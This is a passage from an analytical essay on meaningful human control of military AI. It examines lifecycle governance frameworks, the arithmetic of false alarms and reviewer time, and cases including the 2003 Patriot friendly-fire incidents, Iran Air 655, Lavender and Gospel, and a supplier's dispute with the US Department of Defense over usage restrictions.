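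These scholars also argue that worries about a gap in responsibility are misplaced, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. That chain exists, but it may not include anyone who understood what the system would do. The lifecycle argument has the same weak point, because it assumes that people who influence a system also control it.

### Supplement or replacement?

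The lifecycle argument could appeal to a government that wants fewer people involved in attacks. Officials could list everyone who designed, tested, reviewed and bought a weapon, and say that it already reflects human judgement. Some of Conn and Bode's wording might help these officials. Conn and Bode want to "move on from asking whether or not human control exists", and they accept that it can be reasonable to hold well-trained commanders accountable even without direct control over a specific use of force. Assaad co-wrote both the article with Dorsey and the case for human command, which suggests that she sees no conflict between governing the whole lifecycle and loosening supervision in use.

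Bode and her co-authors intend to supplement human control at the point of use, not replace it. Bode and colleagues write that human agency "cannot rely exclusively" on the end of the targeting process, which implies that the end still matters. Conn and Bode say that political and military leaders must remain responsible for decisions to use force. They also want testers to raise the alarm if a system seems to turn its users into "button pushers", which implies that earlier decisions cannot replace users' judgment.

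Many definitions of meaningful human control already combine control early and late in a system's life, rather than requiring a choice between them. Hepworth and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that found four common elements: trained and informed operators, a real chance to intervene, reliable and well-tested design, and accountability over the whole life of the system.

However, Bode and her co-authors don't say how much judgement must remain at the time of use, and the answer doesn't follow from their premises. A reasonable test is whether people at an earlier stage could have answered the question that matters in the attack. A ship's crew can decide in advance to shoot down anything that approaches at missile speed on the open sea, because they already know almost everything they would need to know when they fire. The designers of the weapon that attacks lorries could not have decided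 in advance what it should do about an evacuation, and neither could the officer who launched it before the town caught fire. That weapon still needs good design and careful testing, but it also needs someone who can see the road and stop the attack.

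## What would people have to decide and check at each stage of a military system?

*A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), a white paper from IEEE's standards arm, IEEE SA, divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages. It is meant to identify the technical questions that people must answer to meet legal requirements, and to help establish who is responsible at each stage. Conn and Bode, who belonged to the group that produced it, consider it the most comprehensive lifecycle framework for the military so far, though no state is required to follow it.

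The AutoPractices Project, which Bode leads at the University of Southern Denmark, used the nine stages to organise more practical advice. It collected the views of 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields, and from every region of the world, through surveys, interviews and workshops. Its toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), contains 54 practices and is the source of most entries in this table. The toolkit doesn't specify a record for training or for political decisions, so those two entries are only suggestions.

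| Stage | Who mainly decides | What they would have to ask | Record they would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before development | Political and strategic leaders | Is AI suitable for this job? Where and against what may people use it, and how much risk is acceptable? | Objectives, limits on use and risk thresholds |
| 2. Research and development | Designers, researchers and developers | What is missing from the training data? Can users tell from the screen when the system is failing? | Where the data came from, who labelled them, and their known gaps |
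| 3. Procurement | Officials who buy equipment | Does the product serve our objectives or the seller's? | Mismatches between the product and the objectives |
| 4. Testing | Engineers and computer scientists, with legal and ethical advisers | Does the system work in the expected conditions? Can users make lawful decisions with what it shows them? | Test results, limitations and malfunctions |
| 5. Training and integration with users | Officials who design training, and instructors | Do users know what the system can't do, and how to respond when it fails? | What each user has learned, and about which version |
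| 6. Political and strategic considerations | Political leaders and senior officers | Could the system escalate a conflict or make force easier to choose? | Reasons for approving or refusing its use |
| 7 and 8. Command and tactical use | Commanders and operators | Are these the conditions we planned for? Should we slow down, override the system or switch it off? | Logs of targeting decisions, malfunctions and users' own accounts |
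| 9. Review, reuse or retirement | Commanders who have used the system, with a panel of other experts | Should we keep, update, pause or discontinue it? | A comparison of results with the risk thresholds |

Although the stages are numbered, many overlap and some can begin at about the same time. Five activities continue throughout: legal and ethical evaluation, the handover of responsibility and knowledge, training, testing and maintenance, and risk assessment. To establish who is responsible, Conn and Bode give most weight to these activities, to the decisions made before development and to training.

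Eighteen of the 54 practices belong to the first two stages, and only three belong to procurement. Three seems too few, because many armed forces buy finished products and have little influence over how a company made them. The AutoPractices Project admits that it is hard to involve users in the first two stages when an army buys a system off the shelf. Such an army would have to ask the seller the questions from those stages and refuse to buy if the answers were poor.

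Bode and colleagues set out twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across the lifecycle. All four of them also worked on the toolkit, and the problems it describes can be sorted under the same headings. Technical problems can start with the training data in stage 2. If all the images come from one region, the system may not work in another. Some ethical problems start earlier, when leaders judge whether routine use will erode the skills people need to check the system. Others arise when designers present options on a screen in a way that steers users towards one of them. In testing, lawyers and engineers have to answer the central legal question of whether users get enough information to obey the laws of war. Strategic problems can start in procurement, if an army becomes dependent on one supplier, and return in stage 6, when leaders consider the risk of escalation.

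A problem at one stage can also cause a different kind of problem later. If developers don't record a gap in the data, a commander may use the system in the wrong place and unknowingly break the law.

### An invented example: flagging military vehicles

Suppose an army uses a decision-support tool to find military vehicles in aerial video. In one hour the tool examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so only 27% of its 67 flags are correct.

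If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged vehicles that are military is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). On a quieter road, where only 2 vehicles in 1,000 are military, about 3.5% of the same tool's flags are right. In a laboratory test on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, 95% would be right. A seller could honestly quote a figure of 95% that would badly mislead an officer using the tool on the quieter road. The AutoPractices Project advises governments to do their own testing instead of relying on results from a seller or even an ally.

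If one person reviews all 67 flags within the hour, she has only 54 seconds to decide whether each lorry belongs to an army or a farmer. Without the tool, she would have had 3.6 seconds for each of the 1,000 vehicles. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) gives this kind of reason for combining people with machines: data now arrive too fast, and in too great a quantity, for people to make informed decisions unaided. Even with the tool, she has to find the 49 mistaken flags among the 67.

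| Number | What it depends on | Who sets it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicles an hour | The area, the time of day and the number of cameras | Commanders in stages 7 and 8, within limits from stage 1 and with equipment from stage 3 |
| 20 military vehicles | The enemy's movements and where the army uses the tool | The enemy, though commanders choose the place in stages 7 and 8 |
| 90% detection and 5% false alarms | The data, the labels, the model and the score at which it raises a flag | Developers in stage 2; testers measure both rates in stage 4 |
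| 27% of flags right | All of the rates above | Nobody; testers could calculate it in stage 4 if leaders had said in stage 1 where the army would use the tool |
| One reviewer | Staffing | Commanders in stage 7, with advice from the people who plan training in stage 5 |
| 54 seconds for each flag | The number of flags and of reviewers | Nobody; users could have predicted it in stage 3, and testers in stage 4 |

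Nobody chose the 27% or the 54 seconds, although those numbers probably matter most to the driver of a wrongly flagged lorry. Each person in the table could do their job competently without seeing either number. Somebody has to combine information from several stages to work them out, which is a good practical reason to pass records from one stage to the next.

Developers could reduce false alarms by raising the score that the tool requires before it flags a vehicle. Suppose this lowered the detection rate to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. The tool would then flag about 25 vehicles an hour, 60% of them correctly, and the reviewer would have almost two and a half minutes for each. But it would miss five military vehicles instead of two. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the army weighs missing a tank against attacking a civilian. Political and military leaders should settle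 that in stage 1, but a developer may settle it by accident when choosing a default score.

A second reviewer would also help. If the two split the flags between them, they could spend about 107 seconds on each. If both checked every flag, each reviewer would still have 54 seconds per flag, but one might catch what the other missed. The AutoPractices Project suggests a similar arrangement for targeting decisions.

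### Human Readiness Levels

In August 2025 the US Department of Defense adopted a standard for Human Readiness Levels, which rate from 1 to 9 how ready a technology is for people to use. They correspond to NASA's older readiness levels, which rate the maturity of the technology itself. The rating depends on how far a project has evaluated the system with its human users in mind. The levels are meant to ensure that the project has considered, designed for and tested human use before the system moves to its next stage.

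The vehicle tool might do well on NASA's scale, since the software works as specified, but badly on this one. In a trial, reviewers with 54 seconds for each flag might approve most of the flags on civilian vehicles. The project should then stop until the developers reduce the false alarms or the army finds more reviewers. The army would still have to decide how many wrong approvals are too many, because the scale measures readiness against the mission's own objectives.

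A trial of this kind could also help designers interpret an existing American rule. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as quoted in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". A designer can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether 54 seconds is enough. Measuring the error rate at 54 seconds would at least give people evidence for debating the question.

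Conn and Bode call the readiness levels "a proven framework", but elsewhere in the article they say only that initial research suggests such models lead people to consider users more throughout the lifecycle, citing a 2019 report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. That is welcome, but it doesn't show that users then make fewer mistakes. Adoption of a standard also doesn't show how many projects use it or whether a low rating has ever held a project back.

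### Weapons reviews that begin during design

A weapons review can stop a project on legal grounds. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is a legal question, so Conn and Bode aren't quite right to describe the article as a requirement to test weapons for predictability. Still, lawyers can hardly answer the question for an AI system without good test results.

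The duty covers study and development, so lawyers can start their review before the product is finished. Suppose a lawyer joins the vehicle project during design and asks how a reviewer should confirm that a flagged lorry is military. If the developers have no answer, they can still change the screen, perhaps to show the original video and the data that led to the flag. A lawyer who first sees the tool after the army has bought it can approve it, reject it or restrict its use, but redesigning it would be slow and expensive.

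Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO illustrate this with an invented case in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. An urban base is under attack from car bombs, and its commander installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a vehicle as it speeds towards the gate, though there may be innocent people in the line of fire. A weapons review before the guns are used leads to requirements for the operator's screen and for what the guns do automatically if something fails.

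The AutoPractices Project suggests combining the review with testing, so that lawyers and operators work alongside the engineers. This should help lawyers understand the technology, but a lawyer who has spent two years shaping a system may find it hard to reject. An army could reduce this risk by asking a different lawyer to make the final decision.

It is also unclear whether the vehicle tool would need a legal review, since it recommends targets but doesn't attack them. Conn and Bode mention current work to extend guidance on legal reviews to decision-support systems. If the developers retrain the tool on new images, its error rates may change, and the old review's conclusions may no longer hold. The AutoPractices Project recommends retesting systems after updates and adding extra safeguards, including legal reviews, for systems that keep learning in the field.

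Weapons reviews are an established legal procedure, but Conn and Bode report that there are no common standards for testing AI in defence, and that efforts to create consistent testing processes are at a very early stage. Two states could therefore review the same vehicle tool conscientiously and reach different conclusions.

### Policy knots

The idea of a "policy knot" comes from a 2014 article on social computing by Jackson, Gillespie and Payette. They argued that researchers should study policy, design and practice together, because each changes the others over time. Conn and Bode want to apply the idea to military AI through regular exchange between policymakers, developers and users.

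In the vehicle project, leaders might write a policy that an officer must review every flag. The developers expect about ten flags an hour and build a simple screen with an "approve" button. In the field, the officers get 67 flags an hour, and after a few weeks they start approving them in batches, though everyone can still claim to have followed the policy. If leaders, developers and officers met regularly, the leaders would hear about the batches and could limit the flags per hour, and the developers could build that limit into the software.

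People can use a policy knot to find out that a project ought to stop, but they can stop it only if someone at the meeting has the authority to do so. Conn and Bode recommend policy knots but give no example of an armed force that has tried them, so for military AI they remain a proposal.

### Records and feedback

The AutoPractices Project recommends that developers record who selected, labelled and evaluated the training data, which measures of bias they used, and whether someone could have tampered with the data. During use, an army should keep logs of its targeting process, with more detail for high-risk systems. The army could also use a "black box" like those on airliners, though this might simply be a connection to remote storage. The black box should record what the people involved saw and understood, as well as technical data.

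For the vehicle tool, the most useful record might be a single page kept with it. The developers would state its error rates and where they filmed the training images. The testers would add the share of flags they expect to be right in each planned area, and the trainers would add how long reviewers need. A commander could then see that the tool is a poor choice for the quiet road. The AutoPractices Project asks for good documentation and for assurance that people have read and understood it.

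Records also have to reach someone who can act on them. At informal exchanges at the UN in June, Bode (2026) said that armed forces should set up channels to pass knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command. She added that the effect of gathering feedback depends on whether the organisation is open to it. An officer who expects to be reprimanded for slowing down an operation is unlikely to report that he can't keep up with the flags.

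Assaad and Hepworth (2025) compare an AI system to an aircraft, which in their view includes its designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots because it couldn't operate without them. A pilot's report of a fault, for example, is useful only if it reaches the people who maintain and build the aircraft. Military AI has less of this structure. According to the AutoPractices Project, no transparency standards currently address a system's design, data and models.

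Retraining on feedback can also entrench mistakes, as it can with police records. If reviewers wrongly approved civilian lorries as military, retraining would lead the tool to classify similar lorries the same way. The AutoPractices Project therefore recommends checking feedback before using it to update a system, and warns against applying lessons from one setting directly to another. It also says that systems may go through "tiny AI lifecycles" during use as they collect and learn from data, and that each change needs evaluation.

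Reviewers also see only the vehicles the tool flags. It leaves 933 unflagged in the hour, two of which are military. An army that relies on reviewers' complaints will gradually learn about false alarms but may never learn what the tool misses. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the unflagged vehicles, which would have to be large because only about one in 470 is military.

### TNO's feedback loop

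Heijnen and colleagues developed the Socio-Technical Feedback loop (SOTEF) because principles for the responsible use of AI, such as NATO's, didn't come with a comprehensive way to apply them over a system's whole life. SOTEF has four connected loops. In governance, legislators and officials set the rules. In design, people decide what the humans and the AI will each do, and turn laws and values into specifications. Development includes building the software, training the users and preparing their organisation. In operation, people configure the system for a mission, use it and review how it went. Each slower loop sets limits for the faster ones inside it, and experience from the faster loops can lead people to change the rules.

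The method is stricter than the IEEE framework's list of stages about who makes some decisions. Heijnen and colleagues don't want developers to decide how a moral value should affect a system's behaviour. In their view, the developer choosing the vehicle tool's flagging score should send the question back to the design loop, where legal, military and other representatives can answer it. The design should include a process for doing this.

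They also identify an often neglected step between the end of development and the start of a mission, when someone has to adapt the system to a particular place and task. Methods to support this step are still lacking. For the vehicle tool, this is when someone could notice that very few vehicles on tomorrow's road are likely to be military, and either raise the score required to flag a vehicle or leave the tool off.

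Heijnen and colleagues also list methods of control and sort them by how quickly they take effect. Some take more than a day, such as passing a law against using AI in cities, choosing training images of representative "hostile vehicles", or fencing the area where a machine works. Planning a mission together with the AI takes between ten seconds and a day, and a remote operator can take over a machine in less than ten seconds. They add that the real limits depend on the situation. This matters because the middle class includes both a reviewer who has 54 seconds and one who has six hours, even though their jobs are different.

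Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may lack the time or money to take part, or may fear losing their independence if they help design a weapon. They also note that people often judge right and wrong by instinct and struggle to put their values into words, and suggest using scenarios and virtual reality to help.

They would also like to involve groups that are not usually consulted, such as citizens in a mission area. In a scenario about an armed drone, the European Defence Agency (EDA) similarly counts civilians near the target as stakeholders, along with the operator, the support team and the commanding officers. It is hard to see how an army would consult civilians on territory it is about to attack. In practice someone would have to speak for them, and if the army chose that person, it might avoid anyone likely to object.

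### Retirement

Only four of the 54 practices concern the last stage. Commanders and other experts should review whether the system met its objectives, compare its results with the risk thresholds, pass their findings to leaders and developers, and retest the system after any update. The review panel can decide to keep, update, pause or discontinue the system, and the army may be able to reuse the hardware. The panel should also record where the system's data came from and what happened to them, in case they are needed for another project.

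This covers how to review a system better than how to retire one. The army might have to retire the vehicle tool if the enemy started moving troops in civilian vans, because the definition of a military vehicle it was built on would be out of date. Its error rates would rise gradually, and unless the army had set a limit in advance, someone could always argue for keeping it another month. The army would also need analysts who could still identify vehicles themselves. That is a good reason to ask in stage 1 whether routine use will erode people's skills, as the AutoPractices Project recommends, because by stage 9 the analysts may have lost them.

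The toolkit also barely covers decisions that people made with a tool before it was retired. Like a hospital with a faulty triage model, an army that found a serious fault in the vehicle tool would need the old logs. It would use them to identify the attacks that relied on the tool.

### Would these frameworks become checklists?

A sceptic could say that an army will fill in the forms for all nine stages and then do what it had already planned. *Dimensions of autonomous decision making* (2021), from the American research organisation CNA, could supply plenty of material for such forms. It identifies 13 categories of risk to consider before handing a decision to a machine, derived from a list of 565 "risk elements". *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that a civilian list of questions for AI projects asks whether the organisation has ensured there is a stop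 button or another way to abort an operation safely. The team behind the vehicle tool could truthfully answer yes without revealing that the reviewer has 54 seconds for each flag.

Participants in the AutoPractices Project had the same worry. The toolkit warns that a checklist of legal and ethical frameworks may be "instrumentalised in support of delivery", meaning that staff use it to get the product out instead of to test it. The project recommends using precise measures in varied scenarios and allowing testers to conclude that an army shouldn't deploy the system. But the toolkit is itself a list of 54 items, and it recommends checklists and flowcharts as part of risk assessment.

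Lists are useful because no project team would think of everything unaided. CNA's 565 elements came from hundreds of documents by people on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons. But lists become a problem when a team can answer their questions with just "yes". An army could ask how many of the 49 wrong flags reviewers catch in the time they will have, instead of asking whether a person reviews each flag. It could agree before the trial to stop the project if they catch fewer than 45, and give that decision to someone whose promotion doesn't depend on the tool.

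This would be harder to evade, but a team could still choose easy images for the trial or use its best reviewers on a quiet morning. Independent testers, whom the AutoPractices Project recommends, would make this less likely. A bigger weakness is that none of these frameworks supplies the number 45 or any other threshold. The toolkit deliberately leaves such details to each organisation because systems and settings differ. That is reasonable, but it allows a government to adopt all 54 practices and set thresholds so low that no project ever fails.

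### Evidence that the procedures work

According to the AutoPractices Project, defence organisations already apply many of the 54 practices to other military systems. The case for using them with AI comes mainly from the experience of the 49 participants, which is a reasonable basis for advice but doesn't show how much difference the practices make. Heijnen and colleagues were still refining their method by applying it to realistic cases when they published it, and they reported no results.

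An army could test the main assumption with a small, fairly inexpensive trial. It could show reviewers recorded video in which it already knows which vehicles are military, vary the time they have for each flag from 54 seconds to three minutes, and count how many civilian vehicles they approve. It could then repeat the trial with a screen that reviewers had helped to design. If neither the extra time nor the better screen reduced the errors, the army would have good reason to doubt that a human reviewer makes the tool safe enough to use.

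## What do military cases show about the effect of earlier choices?

During the 2003 Iraq war, American crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Patriot followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the way a triage model is. But it could classify targets and fire at them by itself, and official inquiries left a fairly detailed public record of what people had decided beforehand.

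### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, the Tornado had just begun its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery saw on their radar the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The Patriot system queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a transponder that answers coded signals, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

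The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The board didn't sort them into choices and faults, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Factor | What had happened | Choice or fault |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat | Choice |
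| Rules of engagement | The rules for self-defence did too little to protect friendly aircraft | Choice |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on false alarms | Choice |
| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider airspace | Choice to operate without it |
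| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | Human omission, perhaps due to poor communications |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had failed, probably through a loss of power, and the crew didn't know | Technical fault |
| Aircraft routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries | Choice |
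| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | Choice |

Only one of the eight is clearly a technical fault, and people contributed to that one too. The aircraft's warning system did not report every kind of IFF failure, and procedures didn't require a check with a control authority after take-off. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended changing both.

The fault still mattered, because the board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the attack. The board also thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's path was changing. When removing any one of several causes like these would have prevented an accident, it makes little sense to ask which one was decisive.

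The American investigation gave a narrower explanation. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and reported that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. This is compatible with the British findings, but it suggests that the main problem was on the aircraft.

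### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened next.

About a week later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the software was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile searched for the supposed ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

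The false track was a technical fault, but only days earlier commanders in the field had chosen to combine standby launchers with automatic mode as a safety measure. With this combination, an order to ready the launchers would cause them to fire. Orlikowski's practice lens probably explains this accident better than a theory about designers.

### The years before 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. Studies before it entered service in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

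In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of the response, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley says that the Army came home overconfident and then cut its crews' training and experience level. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning against relying on automation this way, but failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training. After the 2003 incidents, the Army's chief of air defence asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", according to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

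Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught crews about it. Training exercises had shown that the encrypted IFF system performed poorly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said it was puzzled that this had never led to a proper fix.

The Board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited this war poorly. They would have suited a heavy missile attack, but crews had to pick out nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced about as many false targets as real ones. The hypothetical vehicle-spotting tool had the same problem on a quiet road, where nearly all its flags were wrong.

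Ding blames the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which officials fix the requirements at the start and users test the product only near the end, when it's too late to change the basic design. He compares this explanation with two older ones. In his theory of normal accidents, Charles Perrow argues that complex, tightly connected systems inevitably fail through unexpected interactions. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations argue that experienced and wary staff can prevent most such failures. Ding accepts that Perrow's theory fits the false track and that the high-reliability research fits the inexperienced crews, but points out that many of Patriot's identification problems were expected and beyond a crew's power to fix.

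He is persuasive about the Tornado, but a different method of development might not have saved it, because the Army already had feedback from tests, exercises and Hawley and did not act on enough of it.

Ding's positive example is an airlift planning tool that Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, developed in short cycles with the tool's users. During the 2021 evacuation from Kabul, the tool had trouble loading because of the number of flights, and the developers fixed it within 12 hours with users' help. This is encouraging, but as Ding acknowledges, it was one mission, and a planning error would have had different consequences from a missile launch.

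### Other air defence systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for similar problems across air defence. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and examined several failures, including Patriot's. They found that decades of automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors. These supervisors often didn't understand how the system produced its outputs, knew too little about the situation, and had too little time to think. They argue that militaries came to accept this reduced role as normal through routine practice, without openly deciding that it was enough.

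The catalogue is good evidence of how widespread automation has become, but weaker evidence about operators' judgement, because a list of a system's features doesn't show how a crew behaves on an ordinary day. Bode and Watts rely heavily on accidents for evidence about that judgement.

In one of those accidents, in 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding found that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so crews had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during combat.

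The missing display may not have caused the disaster. According to another account, Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to an American aircraft that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard, correctly, that the American aircraft was descending. An alert about the change in track numbers might have helped more than Jaffe's display.

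### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it wrong about 10% of the time. They also said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

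If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 people in about 206 hours. Both results are only calculations from the reported figures, and not everyone on the list was necessarily reviewed this way or attacked.

The officers also described earlier choices. One said that the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run interior security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Another said that lowering the score at which someone counted as a suspect produced more targets. So the 10% figure depends on whom the military chose to call a militant, and someone using a narrower definition would count more errors.

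The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. Outsiders have not been able to verify the error rate, the review times or the size of the list. The officers' accounts are serious evidence because they are detailed and support one another, but they were all reported by one journalist and may not describe practice across the whole military.

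The Israeli military has acknowledged using Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and has said that a person compares its recommendations with their own identification of the target. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that the targeting unit had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now produce 100 a day with the help of AI. At that rate, the military would have needed many more reviewers to give each target the same attention as before, though the rate alone doesn't show that the reviews were careless.

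Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, uses public sources to compare Israeli and Iranian systems by function, and clarifies what outsiders don't know about them. Faris found too little evidence to assess any Iranian system for generating targets, so the comparison can't show that Iran lacks one. Even for Lavender and Gospel, Faris has low confidence in the evidence on accuracy.

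The two countries appear most alike in autonomous platforms and swarms, which include Iran's loitering munitions. People control these systems mostly before launch, by setting limits like those on Wood's anti-tank weapon. Faris concludes that human control depends less on how sophisticated an algorithm is than on how many options it produces in the time people have to question them. The ratings are one author's judgements, and the current version omits earlier scores out of 100 because the evidence couldn't support such precision. But the conclusion is sensible, and it leads to a practical proposal that software should stop presenting new targets once its reviewers have as many as they can properly check.

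### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led a person to reject it. It's hard to detect in the field because investigators rarely know what an officer would have decided without the machine, whereas an experiment can compare decisions made with and without it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Results also varied with the difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence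 and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than none if it gives officers confidence in AI without teaching them how it fails. But the participants were members of the public, who had no commander, no fear for their lives and no training in the task. Training may not remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

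The evidence from serving Patriot crews is less controlled but closer to real conditions. Hawley writes that after 2003 the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar incidents still occurred when it tested new software. They were particularly common when a test departed from its script and crews met situations they had not trained for. He doesn't give a rate, so his account can't show how much the new training helped.

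### The people in between

Integrators, the people who fit a system into an existing organisation, might have caught some of these problems. Integrators include project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. Müller and colleagues, who first set out their argument in 2025, expect them to face several kinds of difficulty when governments use AI for advice on going to war.

Integrators may work for ministers or generals who can overrule or dismiss them, and so may keep quiet about a risk. An AI adviser for a head of government can't be tested in the ordinary way, by trying two versions on many people, because it has only a handful of users, who change with each administration. Developers and users may also misunderstand each other. When the US military tried out a planning tool in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible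 methods its developers had provided. Finally, nobody can easily tell whether advice to start a war was wrong, because nobody knows what would have happened without the war.

Müller and colleagues support these predictions with historical cases that don't involve AI. In 2025, for example, senior American officials discussed a planned attack on Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. Müller and colleagues think that trained integrators would have spotted the danger. That is plausible, but the officials could also have ignored the integrators' warnings.

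The Patriot case supports the prediction about power fairly well. Hawley knew both the system and the research on how people work with automation, so he was close to being an integrator, but his warnings had little effect. According to Ding, the US Navy also had such experts but did not consult them when it modernised its ships' bridge controls. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and engines, and ten sailors died. Investigators partly blamed the touch-screen controls. The crew were also exhausted and poorly trained, so better advice about the screens might not have prevented the collision. In a later Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

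### A supplier that sets limits

A company that supplies a model can also try to control how an army uses it. Anthropic began offering its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies in late 2024, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million.

A dispute between the department and Anthropic became public in early 2026. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, cite reports by Reuters, the *Washington Post* and the Associated Press that the department treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over restrictions on using its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Wei and Shu relied on press coverage and wrote in March 2026, so their account doesn't establish what either side offered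 or cover later developments.

Wei and Shu see suppliers' restrictions on how their models are used as a threat to a state's authority over its own military decisions. A supplier can restrict uses in its terms or train a model to refuse certain requests. It can also change or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Wei and Shu want governments to put their own software between any commercial model and a military decision, so that they can replace the model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

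There is a reasonable case for this, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. However, a supplier's restriction is also a human touchpoint, and it can prevent a use that nobody inside the government is willing to stop. A government that can easily switch models can also replace a restrictive supplier with a more permissive one. The design Wei and Shu recommend would therefore protect the state from arbitrary suppliers but also weaken a possible check on the state.

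The dispute shows that a supplier tried to shape military use and that its customer had ways to resist. The published reports cover the terms of use, not particular operations, so they don't establish whether the restrictions changed what any unit did.

### Selection, secrecy and hindsight

People study accidents much more often than uneventful days. Patriot's automation and its crews' habit of trusting it contributed to the friendly-fire incidents, but the same system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. An analyst who looked only at the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns would conclude that the Army should never have trusted the software. Judging that choice fairly would require comparing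 batteries whose crews had different training, and counting both the friendly aircraft they hit and the missiles they missed.

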